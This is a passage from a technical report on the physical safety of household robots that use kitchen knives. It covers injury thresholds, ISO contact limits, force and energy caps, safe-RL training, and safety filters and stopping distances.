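Kirschner and colleagues also reworked the data from the two earlier studies to get energy thresholds for three contact shapes. The table shows the lowest and highest thresholds across these shapes. The last column gives the speed at which an effective mass of 3 kilograms reaches the lowest threshold.

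| Contact with a hand or finger | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold | Speed limit at 3 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, head-on | 0.050 J | 0.087 J | 0.18 m/s |
| Unconstrained, head-on | 0.15 J | 0.91 J | 0.32 m/s |
| Unconstrained, glancing | 0.78 J | 2.68 J | 0.72 m/s |

At 0.25 metres per second, the speed of the silicone test, an effective mass of 3 kilograms carries

½ × 3 × 0.25² ≈ 0.09 joules.

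This is above the constrained thresholds for all three shapes, even though none of them had a sharpened edge. To find the speed that meets the lowest threshold, an engineer turns the formula round:

v = √(2E/m) = √(2 × 0.0496 / 3) ≈ 0.18 metres per second.

The first study concluded that contacts below 0.5 metres per second could avoid open wounds even when the person's hand is trapped. Under the newer thresholds, that speed would be acceptable only for an effective mass below about 0.4 kilograms, which is less than many robot hands weigh.

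An arm on a fixed base can work within a limit of 0.18 metres per second without much difficulty. A robot that walks while holding the tool is a harder case, because if it held its arm completely stiff, most of its body's mass could be behind the tool. An effective mass of 66 kilograms, the weight of an average humanoid, would reduce the limit to 0.04 metres per second. In a fall, even with an effective mass of only 3 kilograms, a hand landing at nearly 4 metres per second carries more than 20 joules, over 400 times the lowest threshold.

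An assessor also has to choose the row that matches the type of contact. A child's hand flat on the chopping board is in constrained contact because the board stops it from moving away from the descending blade, whereas the same hand in mid-air can recoil. Since the robot can't reliably predict which type of contact will occur, the constrained energy limits are the prudent choice anywhere near the board, a wall or a half-open drawer.

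### Why the thresholds do not cover a kitchen knife

The 2026 study includes a chart that helps engineers choose a threshold for each situation. The chart has a separate category for sharpened, knife-like tools, whose edges are much narrower than 90 degrees. But all the impacts in the three studies used unsharpened aluminium, so none of their measured thresholds applies to a sharpened blade. The force and pressure limits in ISO 10218-2 don't apply either, because they are for blunt contacts with an area of at least one square centimetre.

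The thresholds don't apply directly to a sharper tool, because injury depends on energy density, the energy per unit of contact area. If a kitchen knife concentrated the same energy on a tenth of the area, and nothing else mattered, the lowest threshold would fall to 0.005 joules. An effective mass of 3 kilograms would have to move at less than 6 centimetres per second to stay below it. The factor of ten is invented, and the true one could be much larger. Even at that speed, motors that kept pushing could drive the blade in, as they did in the silicone.

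The result for glancing contact may not apply to knives. The unsharpened shapes did less damage when they slid across the skin than when they struck it head-on, but a sharp edge often cuts better when it slides, which is why cooks draw a knife through a tomato. A light sideways brush from a screwdriver may therefore be safer than head-on contact, while the same brush from a chef's knife may be more dangerous.

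Each threshold is the 5th percentile of the energies of the impacts that broke the skin. This means that about one recorded injury in 20 happened at a lower energy, not that an impact at the threshold has a 5% chance of causing injury. The threshold depends partly on which energies the researchers chose to test. The gentlest glancing impacts with the corner carried a little over 0.7 joules and some of them still cut, so the threshold of 0.78 joules is close to the lowest energy tested. Kirschner and colleagues accept that this threshold needs checking with gentler collisions. The lowest head-on threshold for a free hand, 0.15 joules, has a similar weakness, because the slowest impacts in that study carried roughly that much energy.

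Energy alone predicts injury only loosely. At 70 degrees, half of the impacts that caused no injury carried more than 4.7 joules, about six times the lowest glancing threshold. The thresholds are useful as cautious limits, but an assessor can't use them to estimate how likely a cut is at a given energy.

Using dead pig tissue adds uncertainty. It can't bruise, so some contacts that count as harmless might bruise a living hand. Slaughterhouses also heat-treat pig skin, which toughens it. For comparison, Kirschner and colleagues repeated the drop tests on chicken drumsticks with the same shapes. The impacts that cut the chicken skin had average forces of 78 to 94 newtons, compared with 496 to 1,279 newtons for the pig claws. Chicken skin is thinner than the skin of a human hand, so human values may well lie in between. Pig bone looks like a better substitute than pig skin, since the claws broke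 at about the same force as human fingers in an earlier study of car windows.

The 2026 study argues that the outer layer of pig skin is similar enough to human skin for the S0 thresholds to be comparable, and that human thresholds will not be higher because pig tissue is so robust. If so, any error would come from pig thresholds being too high for people, and a robot that stays just under them might still cut someone. The tests are even less representative of a four-year-old's hand, because none of them simulated a child's skin or the weight of a child's arm.

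All of these thresholds are for hands and fingers. The blade is most likely to touch a hand at a chopping board, but when the robot carries the knife, the tip could hit a small child's eye, where contact that would only dent a finger could destroy sight.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. It would use the same drop rig and pendulums, with new and worn kitchen knives in place of the aluminium shapes, and impacts gentle enough to find the point below which the knives no longer cut. Until someone runs it, an assessor has no measurements to justify calling any contact between a moving kitchen knife and skin safe. A cautious assessor would rate such contact as at least S1, and as S4 wherever the tip could reach the neck or trunk.

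## Setting limits on force, speed and energy

No injury measurements are available for sharpened knives, and the limits that factories use for contact between robots and workers work well for a blunt arm but not for a knife. A knife can injure a hand without exceeding the force limits, and a robot that kept to the pressure limits could not cut anything.

### Contact limits in ISO 10218-2

Part 2 of ISO 10218, revised in 2025, lets a robot work beside people without a fence if any contact stays below set limits for the body part it might touch. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that these limits, first published separately in ISO/TS 15066, are unchanged in the new edition. They add that the standard now treats only a whole application as collaborative, never a robot on its own, so a "collaborative" arm loses that status when someone gives it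 a knife. The table of limits is officially guidance, but Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the main text refers engineers to it and requires them to measure contact forces and pressures.

The sample values below come from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. The standard calls constrained contact "quasi-static" and a brief, unconstrained impact "transient".

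| Body region | Force limit, constrained | Pressure limit, constrained | Force limit, brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 320 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | None given |

The pressure limits also double for brief impacts, except on the head. A contact has to meet both the pressure limit and the force limit. The pressure limit protects skin from corners and edges, while the force limit protects deeper tissue when a broad, padded surface pushes hard without much pressure at any one point.

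The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 adults until it began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and aim to prevent even minor injury. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls the force limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data. In another human study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the ISO limits, but even volunteers who continued to the most pain they could bear rarely had more than minor bruising. For blunt contact with adults, the limits therefore look like reasonable protection against injury, if not against pain, but they are less certain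 for a four-year-old.

A robot needs to know how fast it may move before it touches anyone, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed. The standard treats the body part as a spring between two masses. Zanella and colleagues derive the result as

v = F × √[(1/m_R + 1/m_H) / k]

where F is the force limit, m_R the robot's effective mass, m_H the effective mass of the body part and k the stiffness of the tissue. For a hand, the usual values are 0.6 kilograms and 75,000 newtons per metre. A blunt arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms may then hit a free hand at up to 1.4 metres per second. For a trapped hand, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite, because the hand can't recoil. With the lower force limit as well, the permitted speed falls to 0.30 metres per second.

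### Why the limits do not transfer to a blade

In the earlier example, a 30-newton push on 20 millimetres of blade edge, an area of 0.002 square centimetres, produced a pressure of 150 megapascals, or 15,000 N/cm². That is 79 times the lowest limit for the hand, which is 190 N/cm² on the back of the hand. To stay within this limit, the robot could press with no more than 0.38 newtons, the weight of about 39 grams. A chef's knife resting on a finger under its own weight would exceed it. With a force of 0.38 newtons in the speed formula, the robot could approach a trapped hand no faster than 0.8 millimetres per second.

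Even these figures overstate how useful the pressure limit is. The pain study measured when a dull probe, 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, starts to hurt, and nobody can infer from its readings when a sharp object starts to cut. Behrens and colleagues note that the ISO document does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot. They also cite a classification that counts a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres as sharp, which is 250 times the area of the illustrative blade contact.

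Using the force limit alone would be worse, because the limit of 140 newtons is nearly twice the mean force it took to push a knife through bare skin in the forensic tests.

### The force needed to cut food

In *Dexterous Robotic Cutting Based on Fracture Mechanics and Force Control*, Mu, Xue and Jia bolted a kitchen knife to a robot arm, with a force sensor between them, and cut onions, potatoes, apples and cucumbers. At the start of the final slicing movement through half a potato, splitting the flesh took almost 30 newtons, friction on the blade added 2, and the controller's target force against the chopping board was another 5. The total of 37 newtons is close to the 30-newton setting in the 2026 food-cutting system.

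| Contact | Force |
|---|---|
| Hand pressure limit applied to 20 mm of blade edge | 0.38 N |
| Robot slicing half a potato | About 37 N |
| Knife hitting the board after passing through an onion | 75 N at its peak |
| Knife piercing bare skin, mean of forensic tests | 76.5 N |
| ISO force limit for a trapped hand | 140 N |

On these figures, a cap of 40 newtons would let the robot slice the potato and stay well below the mean piercing force. That margin is misleading, because some stabs pierce at less than the mean force, and drawing an edge across a finger is a different kind of contact from a stab.

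A finger touches less of a knife's edge than a potato does. Mu and colleagues estimated the potato's toughness at 464 newtons per metre, so each centimetre of edge needs about 4.6 newtons to cut through it. If a finger touches only 1.5 centimetres of the edge, a 40-newton push puts about 27 newtons on each centimetre, nearly six times what it takes to cut potato. Skin is tougher than potato and stretches, so the finger wouldn't necessarily be cut, but capping the total force is still a poor way to limit the load on it.

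Lowering the force cap and letting the robot saw doesn't solve the problem either. Sliding a blade sideways greatly reduces the downward force needed to cut, an effect researchers have studied on cheddar and salami. The robot could slice a carrot while pressing less hard, but the same motion would probably also make it easier to cut skin.

A cap of about 40 newtons permits the task, but satisfying the pressure limit would require a cap below half a newton. Measurements on sharp knives might show that the lower cap is stricter than necessary. Still, a force that splits raw vegetables is unlikely to be harmless to a child's finger, since people cut themselves with kitchen knives using ordinary cutting forces.

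### Changing the limit with phase and direction

The robot needs 40 newtons only part of the time. Mu and colleagues divided each cut into three phases. The knife first moves down until the sensor detects the board, then the controller softens the impact for less than a tenth of a second, and finally the edge slides or rolls along the board to finish the cut. An engineer could change the force limit at similar points, allowing perhaps 5 newtons while the robot carries the knife and 40 while the edge is in the carrot.

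Changing the force limit to suit the task lets a blunt arm push hard on a stiff drawer and use less force everywhere else. When the arm is carrying a knife to the cutting board, the lower limit makes it give way sooner if the blade touches someone. This should make a wound shallower, although 5 newtons on a sharp edge may still cut.

If the controller raises the force limit whenever the blade meets resistance, it will do so for a finger as well as a carrot. It is safer to raise the limit only when the blade is within a few centimetres of a board in a known position. Even then, the blade can still press on a finger lying on the carrot with the full 40 newtons.

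Setting a different force limit for each direction helps protect someone standing across the counter. The controller might allow 40 newtons downwards but only 5 along the blade towards its tip, which would weaken a forward stab. The lower limit doesn't protect a hand under the blade, and it can't be zero because slicing needs some force along the blade.

These limits have to be explicit, because a controller that only follows positions applies whatever force it needs to reach them. When Mu and colleagues used position control in the slicing phase, the force on the board kept rising, whereas force control held it at around 10 newtons. Force control also cut better in their potato set-up, where position control let the knife lift off the board and did not cut all the way through.

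### Compliant control and energy budgets

Compliant control makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected the tool to its target position. The basic law is

F = K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)

where x_d is the target position and x the actual one, and v_d and v are the corresponding speeds. K is the stiffness, the force for each metre of error, and D is the damping, which opposes differences in speed and so reduces bouncing. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a blade stuck 2 centimetres above its target presses down with 40 newtons. Mu and colleagues used a version with an added mass term to soften the knife's impact on the board. In the onion test, the force fell from 75 to 11 newtons in 0.068 seconds.

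A person hit by a compliant, blunt arm feels a steady push and can usually push back. The control law also makes a knife press more gently, but it does not cap the force. If the policy keeps moving the target down while a hand blocks the blade, the gap between the target and the blade grows, and so does the force. The controller therefore has to limit the gap, in this case to 2 centimetres.

A softer spring is not always safer. At a given force, the virtual spring stores energy of

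E = F² / 2K.

When a robot presses a knife into a carrot with a force of 40 newtons, a controller that makes the arm act like a spring stores 0.4 joules at a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, but 4 joules at 200. If the carrot suddenly splits, the controller can put much of that energy into the blade unless damping or a speed limit prevents it. The smaller figure, 0.4 joules, is eight times the lowest threshold that Kirschner and colleagues found for a trapped finger with unsharpened tools.

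An energy budget limits how much energy the motors can put into the arm's movement. The controller tracks this energy and stops adding more when the budget runs out. For a blunt arm, this limits the severity of an impact and of any push that follows. It is especially useful for a knife because a force cap doesn't limit how long the robot keeps pushing, and in the silicone test the motors probably supplied most of the energy that drove the blade in.

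Cutting food takes a lot of energy by comparison. The potato's toughness is 0.046 joules per square centimetre of cut surface, so a cut face of 20 square centimetres, about right for half a potato, needs roughly 0.9 joules before friction. With a limit of 0.05 joules, close to the lowest trapped-finger threshold, the knife would stop after about one square centimetre. If force rises steadily with depth, as in the earlier estimate for silicone, 0.05 joules would push the kitchen knife in by 4 millimetres and 0.9 joules would push it in by 17. The robot could release the 0.9 joules in small amounts, each only after the blade had advanced as far as expected in potato. This might limit the depth of a wound, but it would need testing on tissue.

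Speed limits can also draw directly on injury data. In *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (2012), Haddadin and colleagues related mass, speed and contact shape to medically graded injuries. Their motion supervisor calculates the arm's effective mass at possible points of contact and limits its speed to match. A blunt arm can then move quickly in poses where the effective mass at the hand is low and slow down where it is higher. The same method would work for a knife if the injury data covered sharpened blades, but without that data the supervisor has no valid basis for setting a speed limit.

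### Detecting contact, and building a gentler arm

To detect collisions from joint torques, as the DLR arm did, the designer has to choose how large an unexplained torque counts as a collision. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the robot stopped when the external torque in any of its seven joints exceeded 20 newton-metres. If a force acts at right angles to the arm, 0.8 metres from a joint, that threshold corresponds to

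20 N·m / 0.8 m = 25 N.

At 0.4 metres from the joint, it takes 50 newtons to reach the threshold, and a force directed through a joint's axis produces no torque in that joint. Forces of 25 or 50 newtons from a blunt arm are well below the 140-newton limit for a hand, but 25 newtons on a knife is most of the force needed to split a potato. A lower threshold would let the robot react sooner but would also cause more false alarms, because friction and small errors in the model look like contact.

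During cutting, the detector must also allow for the resistance of the food. Mu and colleagues estimated each item's toughness and friction as the knife first pressed into it, then used the estimates to separate cutting forces from contact with the board. They did this only to control the cut, but a safety system could use the same calculation to detect resistance that doesn't match the food. Food varies, however. Their estimate for an onion was 302 newtons per metre, about a third lower than for a potato. A detector set to allow for this variation might not react until the knife was a few millimetres into a finger.

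A lighter arm makes impacts gentler without relying on detection. For a trapped hand, halving the effective mass raises the permitted speed of a blunt arm by 41%. A lighter arm also reduces the energy of a knife's first impact, but the motors can still push the knife afterwards. Using motors too weak to exert more than 40 newtons would cap this force even if the software failed. An arm with such weak motors would struggle to lift a full saucepan, so this design suits a small dedicated kitchen arm better than a general-purpose humanoid.

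Padding spreads the force of a blunt contact over a larger area. Hartmann and colleagues list rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft materials among the measures in the 2025 standard. All of these can make a robot's elbow safer. A knife can have a rounded tip and a sheath for carrying, but its cutting edge has to stay narrow, hard and exposed while it is cutting.

### Placing the limits below the policy

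With a learned policy, these limits belong in a separate, lower-level controller. The policy outputs a target position or force, and the controller calculates the motor commands and caps them. If an operator chopped forcefully in the demonstrations and the policy outputs a target of 60 newtons, a controller with a 40-newton limit still holds the motors to 40. The cap works even if the engineer doesn't know why the policy's output exceeded it.

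For contact measurements, DGUV tells testers to ignore any limit on force or speed that is not a designated safety function, either by switching it off or by assuming the worst case. Even if a policy has pressed gently in a thousand trials, the tester would have to assume the greatest force that the arm and its safety functions allow. DGUV's guide doesn't cover household robots, but this rule makes sense for them too.

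Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard also requires checksums and protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings. With similar protection, a maker could update a household robot's policy without altering its force caps. The maker might still have to repeat some contact-force measurements, because DGUV lists a program change among the reasons these forces can change.

Policies can also work with force directly, as in the 2026 food-cutting system, which made downward force one of its settings. Developers could also use force readings to train a policy to stop pushing when a carrot resists more than usual, but the food-cutting system's developers measured only skill, not whether such a policy would detect a finger.

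A force cap can create new hazards if the policy was trained without it. Suppose the knife jams in a hard carrot at the 40-newton cap. Because the blade hasn't moved, the policy commands a lower position, but the controller doesn't apply more force. The knife may stick until the carrot splits and then lurch into the board. Someone may also reach in to free it, putting a hand at the blade while the virtual spring is fully loaded. Training with the cap on would help, as would programming the robot to withdraw the knife after a second without progress.

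Errors in the tool's mass are harder to notice. A factory engineer can enter the weight of a tool once, and Mu and colleagues calculated the mass of their knife and its fittings in advance, but a household robot may pick up a paring knife one day and a cleaver the next. If the robot is set for a 200-gram tool and the cleaver weighs 500 grams, it registers the extra weight, about 3 newtons, as an outside force. The designer may then raise the collision threshold to avoid false alarms. Zanella and colleagues warn that underestimating the robot's effective mass also makes the speed limit too high. If the effective mass is 4 kilograms but was estimated at 3, an arm moving at the speed limit calculated for a trapped hand carries a third more energy than it should.

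The knife can slip in the robot's grip even when the limits on force, speed and energy are set correctly. Mu and colleagues leave cutting with a hand-held knife for future work, partly because the handle can move in the fingers. If the blade rolls by 20 degrees, about 14 newtons of a 40-newton downward push act across the blade and can drive it off the carrot towards the hand steadying the carrot. The controller may not detect that the blade has rolled.

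The risk of injury also depends on what the arm does after it detects contact. A blunt arm can go limp so that a trapped person can push it away, and DGUV requires a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. If an arm holding a knife goes limp, its weight may press down on the blade, and if its fingers relax too, the knife falls. A better response is to keep the grip closed and lift the knife back along the path it came down, which requires power and a working controller.

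## Keeping the blade away from people

A force cap high enough to let a robot slice a carrot may still let it cut a finger, so the robot has to keep the knife away from people. Developers can train the robot's policy to avoid contact. They can also add a *safety filter*, a separate program that checks each movement the policy outputs and changes or blocks unsafe ones. Training makes dangerous movements rarer, while a filter can rule some of them out as long as its assumptions hold.

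### Training with a safety budget

Copying demonstrations gives a policy no penalty for injury, but developers can add one afterwards through reinforcement learning. The policy practises a task many times, usually in simulation, and collects a reward for progress and a cost for each dangerous event. Constrained training then aims to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ the safety cost, d the budget and E the average over many runs. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. In practice, the training program usually subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple whenever the average cost exceeds the budget.

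*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a VLA in simulated homes. The total penalty for safety violations was 83.58% lower than with the best earlier method, and task success was 3.85% higher. The first version of the work penalized the robot for disturbing objects unrelated to the task and for colliding with fixed parts of the building, but not for touching a person.

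A developer could count each touch of a hand against the budget, but the budget would still limit only the average. Suppose each touch counts as 1 and the budget is 0.01 per run. A policy that touches a hand once in every 100 runs meets it. If only one training run in 100 includes a hand, the policy could cut every hand it encounters and still stay within budget. Putting a hand in every run and lowering the budget would help, but no setting would guarantee that the robot avoids a hand in any particular run.

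*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tries to fix part of this problem by training a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current position. Training rewards only progress on the task when the robot can, and works only on getting back to safety when it can't. In the simulation most like a kitchen counter, an arm had to reach past an upright cylinder on a table. ShieldVLA reached the goal without any violation in 45% of runs, compared with 34% for SafeVLA, and its average safety cost per run was 3.5, compared with 13.4.

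Across five simulated benchmarks, this safe success rate rose by 13 percentage points. Tayal and Nambi report that cost fell by 57% on average, although the five results they list average about 47%. Either figure is a real improvement, but the arm still failed or broke the safety rule in more than half of its runs. They had not tried the method on a physical robot. The method also needs a lot of practice near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare, so a developer would have to simulate a child's hand beside a moving knife thousands of times.

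### A barrier around the hand

A filter can use a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive while the state is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as well, so a state that starts safe stays safe.

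For a knife, h could be the distance from the tip to the nearest hand, minus a margin of 5 centimetres. With α set to 2 per second, the rule gives these limits for a hand that is keeping still:

| Distance from tip to hand | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 85 cm | 0.80 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 45 cm | 0.40 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 15 cm | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 |

The filter picks the permitted movement closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy moves the tip towards a hand at 0.5 metres per second from 15 centimetres away, the filter cuts the speed towards the hand to 0.2 metres per second and leaves sideways motion unchanged. A larger α makes the filter act later and brake harder. A knife travelling at 0.5 metres per second starts to slow 30 centimetres from the hand at α = 2, but at α = 10 it keeps its full speed until 10 centimetres, then brakes five times as hard.

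A moving hand can use up all of the allowed closing speed by itself. If the hand comes towards the knife at 1.6 metres per second, the knife must be still by the time they are 85 centimetres apart, and at 45 centimetres it must be retreating at 0.8 metres per second. An arm that can retreat at only 0.5 metres per second has no permitted movement once the hand is within 60 centimetres. The inequality then gives no guarantee, so the engineer has to account for the arm's real limits when choosing h and α.

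Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter of this type, called AEGIS, that works with an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to get in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The filter encloses the object and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart, using α = 10. In simulation, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the robot could only shift its gripper, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could also turn it.

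Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the robot perceives the obstacle accurately and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Collisions still occurred in 22% to 31% of runs. They attribute these mainly to failures of those conditions, in which the system misidentified obstacles, misplaced them or made them too small, and partly to other sections of the arm, which the filter does not cover.

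### Training and filtering on the same robot

*SafeDojo* (2026) tests AEGIS, SafeVLA and its own training method on the same base policy, so the results can be compared directly. Its method trains the policy inside a model that predicts the video each movement would produce, so no real robot has to hit anything while the policy learns. The table shows results from a simulated arm working around obstacles. Each collision-free rate is the average of the 16 task results at that level, and "safe success" means finishing the task without a collision.

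| Method | Collision-free, training layouts | Collision-free, new layouts | Safe success, training layouts | Safe success, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 64% | 71% | 39% | 43% |
| AEGIS filter | 82% | 89% | 29% | 31% |
| SafeVLA training | 71% | 76% | 45% | 50% |
| SafeDojo training | 73% | 74% | 53% | 50% |

Training completes far more tasks safely than the filter does. This was also true on a real arm with a box in its path, where safe success over 50 trials was 70% for SafeDojo, 36% for SafeVLA and 16% for the filter. But when a robot uses a knife near people, avoiding collisions matters more than finishing the task, because an unfinished task injures nobody. The filter leads in the collision-free columns, by slightly more in layouts that the trained policies had never seen.

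The filter's success rate may be low because pushing the arm off course can leave the robot somewhere that no demonstration covered, and the policy may not recover. Hu and colleagues saw this happen too, although in their tests the filter raised task success from 51% to 68% in the simpler setting. Their base policy hit something in four runs out of five, and the collisions often ruined the task, so the benefit of preventing them outweighed the harm from the detours.

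A developer can use both, training the policy to keep its distance so that the filter seldom has to intervene. Even so, the best figure in the table, a collision in roughly one run out of nine, would be terrible for a robot holding a knife. The obstacles were also household objects rather than people. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier safety tests for VLAs used simple, lifeless obstacles on a table. Its benchmark adds still and moving human hands that hold objects, which is much closer to a child reaching for a slice.

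### Checking that the robot can still stop

A different kind of filter lets the robot move only if it could still stop in time afterwards. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), the controller repeats the following check about 167 times a second:

1. It plans the next small step of the intended movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre.
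2. It calculates all the space that the robot could occupy until it has stopped, and all the space that each part of a person's body could reach in that time at up to 1.6 metres per second.
3. If the two don't overlap, the robot takes the step.
4. If they do, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous cycle.

The robot starts at rest and never takes a step without a verified way to stop, so the guarantee carries over from each cycle to the next. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy chose the movement, so the method suits learned policies.

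Thumm and colleagues measured how much less a robot gets done when it has to avoid injuring people nearby. They recorded six people stacking blocks, driving screws and doing other close work in a robot's workspace, then simulated the robot's behaviour around them. When the robot stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base, it completed 6.8% of its normal motion. Braking at the last verified moment raised this to 59.2%. Their own method, which permits contact if the robot's energy is low enough, reached 92.6%.

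The last figure doesn't apply to a robot with a knife, because the energy limits behind it come from blunt and unsharpened tools. A kitchen robot would have to avoid contact altogether, so 59.2% is the better guide. That figure could well be higher in a home where people don't spend all their time within the arm's reach.

A stopped knife can also injure someone. Thumm and colleagues assume that people don't actively move into a harmful contact, which is reasonable for a padded arm. But if a child runs into a motionless blade at 1.6 metres per second, the relative speed is the same as if the knife had struck a still child at that speed. This is five times the 0.32 metres per second calculated earlier for a 3-kilogram tool without a sharpened edge hitting a free hand. A safe end state for a knife should therefore require more than stopping it. The blade might have to lie flat on the board,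 or sit behind a guard with its tip pointing away from the room.

### How much room a knife needs

The distance at which a robot must start to react depends mostly on how far a person moves before the knife has stopped. In a simple form,

S = v_p(T_s + T_b) + v_k(T_s + T_b/2) + e

where v_p is the person's speed and v_k the knife's, T_s the delay before braking starts, T_b the braking time and e the error in the measured positions. The knife's braking time counts half because it slows steadily. The values below are illustrative, except for the walking speed, which Thumm and colleagues take from a safety standard.

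| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person moves during sensing and braking | 1.6 m/s × (0.15 s + 0.30 s) | 72 cm |
| Knife moves before braking starts | 0.5 m/s × 0.15 s | 7.5 cm |
| Knife moves while braking | 0.5 m/s × 0.30 s ÷ 2 | 7.5 cm |
| Error in the positions of hand and blade | Assumed | 10 cm |
| **Total, from the blade to the nearest hand** | | **97 cm** |

Slowing the knife has a limited effect because the person covers nearly three-quarters of the distance. Even a stationary knife would need 34 centimetres of clearance to allow for the sensing delay and the position error.

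In a kitchen three metres by four, with the chopping board at the middle of a long wall and the knife 30 centimetres from the wall, the 97-centimetre zone covers about a sixth of the room. The family can use the table and the fridge while the robot slices. In a narrow kitchen with a 1.2-metre aisle between two counters, someone walking down the middle passes about 90 centimetres from the knife, so the robot has to stop every time.

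Each extra tenth of a second before braking adds 21 centimetres to the distance. If the robot can interrupt the policy only between action chunks of half a second, the distance grows by more than a metre to about 2 metres, which takes up over 60% of the larger kitchen. The filter therefore has to run underneath the policy, at every control step. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a safety check can itself be so slow that its correct decision comes too late.

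The walking speed may be too low for a home. A child running at 3 metres per second needs 1.6 metres of separation instead of 0.97 metres, and a hand beside the board may already be within both distances before it moves. Distance alone can't protect someone standing at the counter, so the robot has to put the knife away before that person arrives, or a physical guard has to cover the board.

### What the robot must see and know

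All of these calculations depend on knowing where the hand is. The robot's own forearm may hide a child's hand coming up over the edge of the counter until the hand is 20 centimetres from the blade. If the cameras miss one approaching hand in 100, the proof does not cover that hand. AEGIS has a further gap because it asks its vision-language model for only the single most critical obstacle, so it may account for only one of the owner's hands.

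One remedy is to assume that someone might step out of any space the sensors can't see. This is safe but restrictive. If a doorway were 80 centimetres from the cutting board, the robot would have to keep the knife still unless a camera covered the corridor outside.

The filter also has to count the knife as part of the robot. AEGIS draws an ellipsoid around the gripper that extends no more than 12 centimetres from its centre, so most of a 20-centimetre blade would stick out, and the filter could report a safe distance while the tip was touching skin. Cui and colleagues handle this better when they generate example movements for training, because their collision rule includes any object the robot holds. A household robot would need to recognise which knife it had picked up and add its length. It would also need to allow for the handle twisting in the grip, which could use up much of the 5-centimetre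 margin in the barrier example.

Finally, the delays need a known upper limit. An average delay of 0.15 seconds isn't enough if the computer occasionally takes half a second to process an image. A separate timer can trigger the verified stop whenever a new measurement is late.

### Hazards that are hard to write as distances

Some dangers around a knife have no obvious formula for h, such as a handle working loose in wet fingers or half an onion about to roll and take the blade with it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, propose learning such limits from camera images. Their method uses a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the latent state z and predicts how z will change with each movement. A classifier learns which states are failures and gives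 each state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative once a failure has happened.

The margin alone would raise the alarm too late. A knife sliding towards the edge of the counter is still on the counter, so ℓ is positive, even if the robot can no longer catch it. Reachability analysis therefore calculates a second value which, leaving out a discount for later steps, is

V(z) = the largest value, over all the ways the robot could act from now on, of the lowest ℓ it would meet.

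If V is negative in a given state, every available course of action from there ends in failure. At run time, the filter evaluates the movement the policy proposes. If that movement would lead too close to such a state, the filter switches to a second policy trained only to stay safe. Tayal and Nambi use the same kind of value during training instead, then run their policy without a filter.

The filter's weakness is its world model. As Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy point out in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the filter relies on futures that the model predicts, both in training and when making decisions. A model trained without examples of wet handles slipping may predict a firm grip, and the filter will then approve the cut. They try to make the filter steer away from situations unlike its training data. That should help, but it doesn't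 give the kind of guarantee that a measured distance and a verified stop can, so a learned filter is best used in addition to those. It could catch a loose knife that a distance rule would miss. Requests that are dangerous because of their meaning, such as a toddler asking for the knife, need a separate monitor.

### When stopping makes things worse

Thumm and colleagues count a fully stopped arm as safe. This is usually true of an arm bolted to a table, apart from the exposed blade, but a two-legged robot may fall with the knife in its hand if an emergency stop cuts its power.

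A rigid body as tall as an average humanoid takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor from a lean of five degrees. Its head lands about 1.6 metres from its feet, and a raised arm with a knife reaches further. Someone standing just outside the 97-centimetre zone, who is safe by the stopping calculation, could be directly under the falling robot. Brakes that lock the joints when the power fails don't solve this, because they make the robot rigid.

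A balancing robot therefore needs a controlled stop, which halts the blade but keeps the legs powered until the robot has reached a position it can hold without power. Designers can combine several responses, each with its own dangers:

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the knife onto the board | The blade is already over the board | A hand may be underneath, and the knife stays within reach |
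| Release the knife | The blade is resting on the board | From counter height, it lands on the floor at over 4 m/s |
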